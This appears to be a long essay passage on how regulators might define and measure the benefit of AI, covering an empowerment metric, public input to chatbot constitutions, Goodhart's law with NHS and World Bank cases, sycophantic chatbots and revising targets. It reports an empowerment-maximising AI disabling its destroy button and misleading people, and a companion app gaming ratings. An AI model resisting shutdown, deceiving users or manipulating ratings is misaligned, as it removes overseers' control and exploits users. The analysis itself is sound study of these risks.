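The AI converts each person's power W, measured in bits, into a penalty of 2⁻ᵂ and tries to keep the sum of these penalties low. Someone with no choice adds 1 to the total, someone with one bit adds ½, and someone with ten bits adds almost nothing. If two people have one bit each, the total is 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises that person's penalty to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham intend this to work like a minimal individual right.

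The right weakens as more people are involved. Three people with one bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one of them falls to zero bits and the other two rise to three, the total falls to 1.25, so the AI would approve. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), gives the general rule. It multiplies W by a parameter ξ, so that the penalty is 2^(−ξW). One person's last bit is then safe against any gains to *k* others who also start with one bit, provided that *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham used in 2025, this protects a person against one other. Protecting someone against the combined gains of 67 million fellow citizens would take a ξ of about 26. By choosing ξ, an engineer would be deciding how far to protect one person from the interests of the many, which is an old question in ethics.

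Heitzig and Potham analyse simple situations and find that the metric would give an AI several welcome incentives. The AI would offer people a manageable number of options, because people choose badly when they have too many. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, which helps people plan. It would usually divide resources equally and follow social norms that help people achieve their goals. It would also ask for confirmation. By the formula in the 2026 paper, if a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the AI should wait to hear the order twice before obeying.

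In a test of the 2025 version on a small simulated grid, a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that an AI can be useful without knowing someone's goal, at least when one obstacle blocks many goals.

Other incentives are less welcome. The AI would generally let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these results but say it is unclear whether they are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the metric defines it. A regulator could hardly accept that defence for disabling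 the destroy button, because the main reason for having one is that the AI's estimate of its own usefulness may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham themselves call for independent testing for such errors.

The metric's neutrality between goals causes a further problem. Suppose the widower has 1,024 options for an evening, or 10 bits: he can watch any one of 1,023 programmes or visit his brother. If he loses the option to visit, his power falls by about 0.001 bits, and two new programmes would more than make up for it. Yet almost everyone would say he had lost something important. Counting "seeing family" as many goals, or "watching television" as one, could reflect this, but whoever did so would be deciding which freedoms matter, as Nussbaum's list does. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are difficult to compile and require an AI to understand what its options mean to people. They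 suggest that an AI could instead weight goals by its beliefs about what people want, which would bring back the problems with preferences.

### Agreement without a shared theory

If every neutral rule depends on value judgements, the public might as well make those judgements openly. John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people with different religions and philosophies could do so through an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same political principles for their own reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state should not meddle in private belief. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win.

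Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and do not need to find the true moral theory. He discussed three ways to find such principles: looking for an existing consensus, perhaps in human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society; and combining people's actual views by voting or discussion.

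The second method is fair to everyone involved and the most likely to give a regulator a definite answer, but philosophers disagree about what that answer would be because they disagree about how to aggregate gains and losses. People using this method would choose a rule for the companion app without knowing whether they will be among the 900 users who gain 0.2 points or the 100 who lose a full point. Rawls thought people in this position would protect whoever ends up worst off, so they would reject the app. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average, so they would accept it.

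Consensus on AI can extend across the political spectrum. The Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced 33 AI principles whose supporters include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, trade unions and evangelical leaders. In a poll, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 per cent agreed that companies must not use emotional attachment to exploit children. Organisations endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from the Institute for Family Studies to Progressive Democrats of America.

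It is less clear whether this is an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. The supporters share an opponent, which they call Silicon Valley, but some may want different things from AI once they have restrained the companies. Their best-known principles are also limits on what AI may do. One supporter said that AI should work for "the good of the family", which others might define differently. Rawls's own version also requires a judgement, because he sought agreement only among reasonable views, and somebody has to decide which views are unreasonable.

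### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles for training it. In the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

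Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The organisers used these scores, rather than overall popularity, to choose statements. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. A statement that 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small group support has the backing of 87.5 per cent of people, but it scores only 0.19. A statement that 75 per cent of each group support scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The rule stops a majority from ignoring a minority, which is defensible, but the organisers, not the public, chose it.

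About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in the one Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public had decided anything, since the organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, rewrote the rest for training and chose what to do with the result. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

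Later exercises have included people from more countries, but the public still doesn't make the final decision. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot replies, and compared their judgements with its own rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules as a result, but it chose which changes to make. A legislature could do better by saying in advance which questions the public will settle and requiring the regulator to follow the answers.

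The hardest questions may have no answer of this kind. In the 2023 exercise, statements about whether the common good should come before individual liberty divided the two groups, so the method left them out. A regulator deciding on the companion app faces a very similar question, and could ask a citizens' panel to rank three aggregation rules: add up gains and losses, count losses double, or let no sizeable group lose more than half a point. Suppose a third of the panel prefers addition, then double losses, then the group limit; a third prefers double losses, then the group limit, then addition; and a third prefers the group limit, then addition, then double losses. Two thirds then prefer addition to double losses, two thirds prefer double losses to the group limit, and two thirds prefer the group limit to addition. Every rule loses to another, so if the panel votes on two at a time, the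 official who sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

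## What happens when the measure becomes the target

Whichever rule the panel chose for the companion app, the company would learn what the regulator was counting and try to raise it. A target is meant to produce that response. But once a licence or subsidy depends on an indicator, Goodhart's law applies.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. In 1979 the psychologist Donald Campbell added that using an indicator to make decisions also tends to corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) includes the example of teaching to the test, in which teachers raise exam scores at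 the expense of understanding.

Campbell's version should worry a regulator most. If teachers drop everything the test leaves out, pupils lose part of their education, which is worse than a score merely becoming uninformative.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains. They call for different remedies.

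Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the indicator and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that recruits by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Suppose a regulator tests many companion apps, and each app's score is its true benefit plus a measurement error. Benefit and error are independent, both average zero across the apps, and both follow the same bell curve. If an app scores 3, its benefit and its error have on average contributed equally, so its expected benefit is only 1.5. For bell curves of different widths, the formula is

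expected benefit = score × variance of benefit ÷ (variance of benefit + variance of error).

A trial four times as large would cut the variance of the error to a quarter, and an app scoring 3 would then have an expected benefit of 2.4.

Even without cheating, the regulator in this example is disappointed because apps with errors in their favor are more common near the top of the ranking, an effect that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls "Goodhart's curse". A regulator who knows how large the errors are can correct for them by marking down every score.

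The correction is harder when a few errors are enormous. Suppose one trial in a hundred goes badly wrong, so that its error has ten times the usual spread. An app scoring 3 has an expected benefit of about 1.5, but an app scoring 10 has an expected benefit of about 0.1, because a score that high almost certainly comes from a failed trial. The regulator would do better to choose the app scoring 3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of such extreme errors determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful.

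In extremal Goodhart, pressure to raise an indicator pushes it outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Old people who see friends for three hours a week may be happier than those who see them for one. A care home that earned money for every hour of socialising might schedule forty, but almost nobody in the surveys behind the target would live like that. The relationship can change abruptly, so the regulator may get little warning.

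Causal Goodhart occurs when an indicator and a goal are correlated but raising the indicator does not raise the goal. The Global Flourishing Study found a link between attending religious services and life satisfaction that may be partly of this kind, so a ministry that paid people to attend could raise attendance without raising life satisfaction as much as one would expect from the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a chatbot rewarded for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

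In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the indicator. The companion app could ask for ratings just after a pleasant conversation, turn away applicants who seem depressed, or warn users that low ratings might shut it down. This can happen without the company planning it, because software trained to raise ratings can find such methods by trial and error.

### Leaving out something people value

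An accurate and honestly reported score can still do harm if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model in which people care about several attributes of the world but give a machine a score that covers only some of them.

The paper's example is a feed of online content with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, the feed might develop as follows.

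| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Rewarded score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rewarded score rises throughout, while the overall value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A regulator who evaluated the target midway would have judged it a success.

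In this example no attribute can fall below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under these assumptions:

- people value every attribute, and more of each is better
- resources are limited, so that gaining more of one attribute eventually means giving up some of another
- the machine keeps pushing the same score towards its maximum
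- a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result does not depend on how the machine works or on how many attributes the score includes, as long as one is missing.

A regulator's case usually meets the first two assumptions, because any practical target leaves out something people value and users have only so many hours in a day. Whether the third holds depends on how the regulator designs the target. A company that earns a subsidy for every extra point has a reason to keep raising its score, whereas one that only has to reach a pass mark can stop there. Whether the last holds depends partly on other laws. Criminal law limits how far a company can sacrifice its users' physical safety, but no law stops their friendships or writing skills from declining. The theorem therefore applies better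 to a permanent reward for a powerful system that affects things nobody else protects than to a punctuality standard for a bus company.

The theorem concerns what happens eventually, and it doesn't imply that an incomplete target is worse than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. One is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably designed score is then a real gain, but the regulator would need a way to protect things it has not listed. The other is to keep changing the score to reward whatever people would currently gain most from. In the example, the regulator would reward revenue and engagement until the midway point, then stop. This works only if the machine wastes no resources and the world changes slowly enough for the regulator to keep up, so scheduled review is part of the defence against gaming.

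### Ambulances and waiting rooms

England ran one of the largest experiments with enforced targets. From 2001, its National Health Service rated each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, from zero to three stars on a long list of targets. It added ambulance trusts in 2002. Six of the 12 hospital trusts that received no stars in the first year lost their chief executives.

The reported results were impressive. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) records that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Three trusts met this target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05.

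Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes. Trusts also decided themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Official hospital figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of emergency patients seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported being seen that quickly.

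Other trusts reported accurate figures but met their targets in ways that harmed patients. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of treating them within four hours of arrival, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies.

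Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) partly answers this by comparing England with Wales and Scotland, which adopted the same eight-minute target but did not publicly rank their services. Both reached less than 60 per cent of the emergency calls covered by the target in time. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. In England, the most dramatic corrections to the records added at most 6 per cent to a trust's performance, compared with improvements of up to 20 per cent. Falsified times therefore explain only part of the improvement, but it is uncertain how much of the rest was genuine because it was ambiguous which calls counted.

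Response times don't show whether faster ambulances saved more lives. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how often patients' circulation returns after a cardiac arrest, since it would be suspicious if response times improved but this outcome did not. The eight-minute target continued to distort the service for years. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that services sent several vehicles to the same call to be sure of meeting the target, then stood down one in four before arrival.

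The comparison with Wales and Scotland is a good reason to keep targets despite Goodhart's law. Their services had less reason to cheat but also less reason to improve. Bevan and Hamblin argue that any system strong enough to change behaviour will tempt people to game it, so its designers should plan for gaming from the start.

### The World Bank's ranking of countries

Pressure can also corrupt the organisation that produces the measure. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments used it to guide and advertise reforms. As Romer recounts in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, the staff's draft ranking for the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier, but the published edition put it back at 78th.

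The Bank hired lawyers to investigate. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined improper changes to China's data in the 2018 edition and to data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. They found that senior leaders, including the Bank's then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to alter data in China's favour. Georgieva strongly denied this (Shalal, *External Review Finds Deeper Rot in World Bank Doing Business Rankings*). The World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business* that September.

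The Bank was badly placed to rank governments impartially because it also lent them money, advised them, and answered to them as shareholders. A regulator of AI companies could face a similar conflict of interest if its budget came from their fees, or if its minister had promised that AI would make the country happier.

Even without tampering, the Doing Business index was better at describing regulations than at judging reforms. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* draws on interviews with 20 World Bank Group experts. About 60 per cent of the views they expressed supported the indicators as valid measures of their subject, but only 26 per cent supported them as a good way to monitor or evaluate reforms.

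### Chatbots that please their users

Hospital managers and finance ministers can change what they do or what they report. A chatbot can also change how its users feel when they answer the regulator's questions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of designing a chatbot to agree with people.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The three chatbots used the same underlying model with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

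| Measure | Flattering chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood, finding the conversation helpful, feeling better afterwards | Higher |
| Emotional well-being over the study | No detectable difference |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, out of 7 | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |

A regulator who asked users to rate each conversation would therefore prefer the flattering chatbot. One who measured emotional well-being would see no difference, and one who asked about social life would prefer the neutral chatbot. Counting which chatbot users chose would again favour the flattering one. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended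 to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The loss in social satisfaction was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was not one of the trial's primary outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, so flattery could matter less in everyday use. On the other hand, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, unlike most AI companions.

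The main comparison shows that flattery was worse than neutrality for people's satisfaction with their social lives, but not that using a chatbot was worse than using none. People without a chatbot completed the first and last surveys with no task in between, so comparing chatbot users with them would combine the effect of the chatbot with the effect of discussing one's problems 12 times.

An earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI had no group that went without the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, and so did time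 spent with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users, even after accounting for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, and a bad month might make someone both talk more and feel lonelier. The trial did assign the kind of chatbot at random, and people given the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people given text. Among people who talked for the same length of time, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. That comparison could mislead a regulator because it leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking longer.

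Surveys can follow people outside a trial, but they don't establish what causes what. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such loss of contact over three weeks. The loss may take longer to appear, or people who are already losing touch with friends may be more likely to keep using a companion. To test these explanations for the companion app, the regulator would need to randomise access and ask both groups the same questions at the same times over a year or more.

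### Defences and what they cost

Using several indicators makes it harder to raise the score without helping anyone. A chatbot that flattered its users would score well on conversation ratings but less well on social satisfaction. But England's star ratings used about 50 targets and indicators and still did not capture the delayed eye appointments. Bevan and Hood cite a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion when important parts of the work go unmeasured. Each added indicator also costs money to collect and has to be weighted against the others.

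Minimum floors limit how far anyone can sacrifice one good for another, which is why *Optimising for Flourishing* adds them to its Return on Flourishing. English ambulance services were accused of moving vehicles from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. A second rule limited how much rural patients could lose by requiring a response to 95 per cent of the same calls within 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones. Floors don't protect goods that have none, and an organisation comfortably above a floor can let its performance slip.

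The cyberneticist Ross Ashby thought that pursuing a goal meant keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, as the body does with temperature and blood sugar, rather than maximising one of them. Heylighen applies this to AI. For the companion app, the regulator might set acceptable ranges for hours of use, contact with family and life satisfaction. The company would then have no reason to push any of these measures to an extreme, which removes one of the theorem's assumptions. But it would also have no reason to do better than acceptable, because an app that ended most of its users' loneliness would earn no more than an adequate one. And if the regulator tightened the ranges whenever companies did well, companies would learn to hold back. Soviet factory managers tried to exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, because they expected next year's plan to follow this year's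 output.

Bevan and Hood would make measurement less predictable. Drivers may know where speed cameras are without knowing which are switched on. Similarly, a regulator could publish 20 questions and draw five by lot after the year has ended. A company that had coached its users on five questions could expect only one or two of those to count. This is fairer than a secret target because everyone knows the pool and the procedure. But the company still can't be sure beforehand whether it will pass, and changing the questions makes years harder to compare.

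Independent surveys and audits work best against false reporting, as the gap between 96 and 77 per cent showed. The surveyor must not depend on anyone who wants a good result. Inspectors who visit in person can learn things that forms don't cover, and in nursing homes a member of staff usually gives them a useful tip-off. All this is expensive, and patients may misremember how long they waited. Independence also gives little protection if a product has changed how its users judge their own lives, because they will give the same answers to an honest surveyor.

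Randomised evaluation is the best defence against causal Goodhart, because it tests whether the product produced the change. It also helps with lucky errors if the regulator tests the winner twice. In the earlier example with equal variances, an app that scored 3 in its first trial would average 1.5 in a second trial, which is its expected true benefit. But trials are slow, the comparison group goes without a possibly useful product, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a trial ends. A trial also measures only the outcomes its designers chose. If the regulator judged the companion app on life satisfaction alone, even a perfect trial would not show that users had stopped seeing their families, unless this made them less satisfied.

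These defences work better together than separately, but their costs add up. A regulator could reasonably require a long randomised trial of a companion with ten million users, but not of a small firm's recipe app.

### Which conceptions are most exposed

Under any definition of benefit, companies have some easy way to raise their scores, but only some definitions let regulators check those scores against evidence that is harder to fake.

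| Conception | Cheap way to raise the score | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Current morality | Persuade people that whatever the product encourages is acceptable | Records of conduct, such as fraud or neglect |
| Happiness | Flatter users, or ask for ratings at a good moment | Later decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner |
| Flourishing | Improve the easiest items on the list | Health records and tests of skill |
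| Capabilities | Offer opportunities that exist only on paper | Sending people to try to use them |
| Consciousness | Coach people to pass awareness questionnaires | None that researchers agree on |
| Preferences | Create wants that the product can satisfy | Choices after some time without the product |
| Harm limits | Reclassify harms, or refuse risky customers | Deaths and injuries that hospitals record |

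Consciousness is the most exposed to gaming, because a regulator who suspected cheating would have no accepted measure to compare with the score. Preferences and happiness are also highly exposed when the product is a chatbot, since it can influence the person who makes the choice or gives the rating. But if hedonists are right that only happiness is good in itself, a perfect measure of happiness would omit nothing of value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would not apply to it. No such measure exists, and the 0-to-10 rating of life satisfaction is only a proxy for happiness.

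Lists of several goods are easier to defend against manipulation, because a regulator can check some items without asking users how they feel. For example, an AI tutor can flatter a pupil into believing she writes well, but a regulator can check her exam results. Measures of capabilities share this advantage when someone can directly test whether people have a given opportunity. Under both approaches, whatever the list leaves out can still be neglected.

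Harm limits are the hardest measures to falsify when they count deaths and serious injuries, because other institutions record these for their own reasons. They are also the most incomplete, since they don't measure how much anyone is helped. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public, although those patients may have had the most to gain. A companion company could similarly protect its safety record by refusing anyone who mentioned depression.

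## Revising the target and avoiding entrenched values

A regulator who caught a companion company turning away depressed customers would want to change the target, and the right change would depend on what had gone wrong. If the target counts deaths but not refusals, the regulator may only need to add an indicator for refusals. If the indicators are fine but the rule for combining them gives isolated people too little weight, that rule has to change. If it was a mistake to judge companions by harm at all, the conception of benefit has to change. And if the law lets only a committee of companion companies propose amendments, the rule about who may revise the target may be at fault.

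| What changes | Example | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Ask users about contact with family as well as life satisfaction | The regulator, after publishing its reasons |
| Weights | Count each lost point twice | Elected ministers, or a citizens' panel whose answer binds them |
| Conception of benefit | Judge products by capabilities instead of happiness | The legislature, after public hearings |
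| Rule about who may revise | Require a two-thirds vote to change the conception | The legislature by a larger majority, or a referendum |

Indicators should be the easiest to change, because companies soon learn to game them. A new conception of benefit changes the regulator's purpose, so it needs wider consent. Whoever controls the rule about revision can eventually change everything else, so that rule needs the most protection.

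### Sunsets, reviews, triggers and supermajorities

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes repeal easy, because opponents only have to prevent a vote on renewal. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without anyone having to vote against it. Connecticut's pilot scheme for verifying AI models also has a sunset clause, and ends in June 2030. A sunset clause suits an experiment like that one, but it protects future people poorly because they can't lobby for renewal.

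A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider a rule at fixed intervals while it stays in force. This makes it easy to raise a problem, but it is still hard to force a solution because officials can publish a report and leave the rule unchanged.

An evidence trigger reopens the target when a particular finding appears, for example if users' ratings rise for two years while their contact with family falls. It can prompt a revision sooner than a scheduled review would. But its designers have to foresee which evidence will matter, and the trigger is itself an indicator, so companies have a reason to keep it from going off.

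A supermajority requirement makes both good and bad changes hard. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity, an understandable precaution after the Nazi dictatorship. The US Constitution used the same device to protect slavery by prohibiting, until 1808, any amendment to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Entrenchment preserves whatever the drafters believed, even when they were confident and wrong.

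The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines several of these tools. Its members must reassess the controls against current science at least every four years. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the new limits bind every member. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

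### New indicators in Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 similarly separates goals from indicators. It sets seven goals, including a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language, and requires public bodies to adopt objectives that contribute to them. The goals are in the text of the Act, so changing them takes legislation, but ministers choose the indicators. They can revise the indicators after consulting the Future Generations Commissioner, an independent official who looks after the interests of people not yet born.

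Welsh ministers published 46 national indicators in 2016. In December 2021 they added four more, on housing costs, digital inclusion, confidence in the justice system, and journeys on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. They did not have to reopen the debate about what a good Wales would be to add these measures.

Revising the indicators was probably easy because so little depends on them. No public body loses funding when an indicator falls. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, because she read its duty as deliberately general and aspirational. If companies' licences depended on the 50 indicators, they would send lawyers to consultations to contest changes that might hurt them.

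### Repeal in New Zealand

New Zealand's government presented its first "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, and Parliament wrote the practice into law the following year. The law required the finance minister to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide each budget, and the Treasury to report on the country's wellbeing at least every four years. It did not fix the objectives, so each government could define benefit in its own way.

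A new coalition took office in 2023 and set out to remove both duties. The public could comment on New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) until July 2025. The New Zealand Initiative, a business-backed think tank, supported the repeal. WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance Act Submission* opposed it as "a significant step backward for inclusive and forward-looking governance". The bill became law as the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which received assent on 2 April and came into force on 1 July. A finance minister may still announce wellbeing objectives but no longer has to. According to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, the change was meant to keep broad strategic priorities without unduly restricting how governments express them.

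The New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill* (2025) recommended a legal duty to publish the cost of tax breaks, on the ground that legislation would help make the practice "enduring". That argument is awkward because the same document proposed ending the wellbeing duties, which had been in legislation for about five years.

Supporters might have saved the duties with a supermajority clause, but New Zealand's MPs had recently abandoned one. In 2022 they voted to require the support of 60 per cent of Parliament for any later privatisation of public water services. They withdrew the clause within weeks, after constitutional lawyers objected that one majority should not bind the next on an ordinary question of policy. The objection applies equally to wellbeing objectives. Voters had replaced the government that wrote the wellbeing law, so even someone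 who regrets the repeal would find it hard to call it a failure of democratic revision.

### What a discount rate does

A government can keep its goals and its indicators and still reverse many decisions by changing one weight. The discount rate is the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit for each year people have to wait for it. If a benefit B arrives in *t* years and the rate is *r*, then

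present value = B ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

Over long periods, small differences in the rate become enormous. For a benefit of $100 million in 50 years, the results are as follows.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | US guidance of 2023 | $37 million |
| 3 per cent | US guidance of 2003, lower rate | $23 million |
| 3.5 per cent | British government | $18 million |
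| 7 per cent | US guidance of 2003, higher rate | $3.4 million |

A flood barrier that costs $20 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 50 years is worth building at an annual discount rate of 2 or 3 per cent, but not at 3.5 or 7 per cent.

American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that, of the two older American rates, the 3 per cent rate represents how society trades present against future consumption, and the 7 per cent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. The case for the higher rate is that $3.4 million invested at 7 per cent would grow to $100 million in 50 years, so a government that spends more than that on the barrier could have made future people richer by leaving the money in private hands. This argument holds only if someone invests the money and passes the proceeds to the people the barrier would have protected. If analysts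 apply the 7 per cent rate to lives, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing 29 deaths 50 years from now.

*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) sets out the formula behind the British rate. The formula multiplies expected economic growth of 2 per cent by an elasticity of 1, then adds 1.5 per cent for preferring the present. The same elasticity made a pound count for more when it went to the housebound woman than to the man who wanted wine. Here it gives less weight to benefits for future people, because the formula assumes they will be richer. If expected growth were zero, the rate would fall to 1.5 per cent and the $100 million would be worth $48 million today.

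### Circular A-4, rewritten and restored

In April 2023 the US budget office published a draft revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, with a discount rate of 1.7 per cent. It asked for public comments and invited eight peer reviewers. One of them, Cordes, thought 1.7 per cent was falsely precise and probably too low, since it drew on years when monetary policy had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested about 3 per cent, with alternatives from 2 up to 4 or 5. The office rounded the rate up to 2 per cent in the final version, published in November. According to National Law Review, it also dropped the 7 per cent rate and set the rate for very distant effects to fall gradually, reaching 1.1 per cent for the year 2164.

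Under OMB's *Circular No. A-4 Appendix* (2023), the office would update the discount rate every three years, starting in 2026. Agencies could generally keep the rate that was in force when they submitted an analysis, so they would not have to redo their work.

The office never reached that first review. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), that instructed it to revoke the 2023 circular with all its appendices and reinstate the 2003 version. The White House lists the memorandum that did so under 12 February, twelve days after the order, whereas the revision had taken seven months from draft to final text. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 text applied to new proposals from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. It was therefore fully in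 force for about six weeks.

The change then reached everyday analysis. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, describes in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* how, in September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency told staff who estimate the benefits of cleaner air to enter 7 and 3 per cent by hand, because the software still defaulted to 2. It also reports experts' objection that federal law requires peer review of such guidance. Nearly ten months after the order, the government had not asked for any. A defender could answer that the 2003 text was peer reviewed when it was new. Cordes wrote in February 2026 that the 2003 version was still the governing document. He considers it useful but thinks some of the 2023 changes would have improved it.

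No statute fixed the rate, so each president could choose one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) refers to "regulatory ping-pong" between the parties and connects it to the decline of Congress, which passed 68 laws in 2025 while agencies issued 2,441 regulations. This switching is the opposite of lock-in, but it makes long-term planning harder, because a power company deciding whether to build something that will last 40 years cannot rely on either rate.

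### How long an error survives

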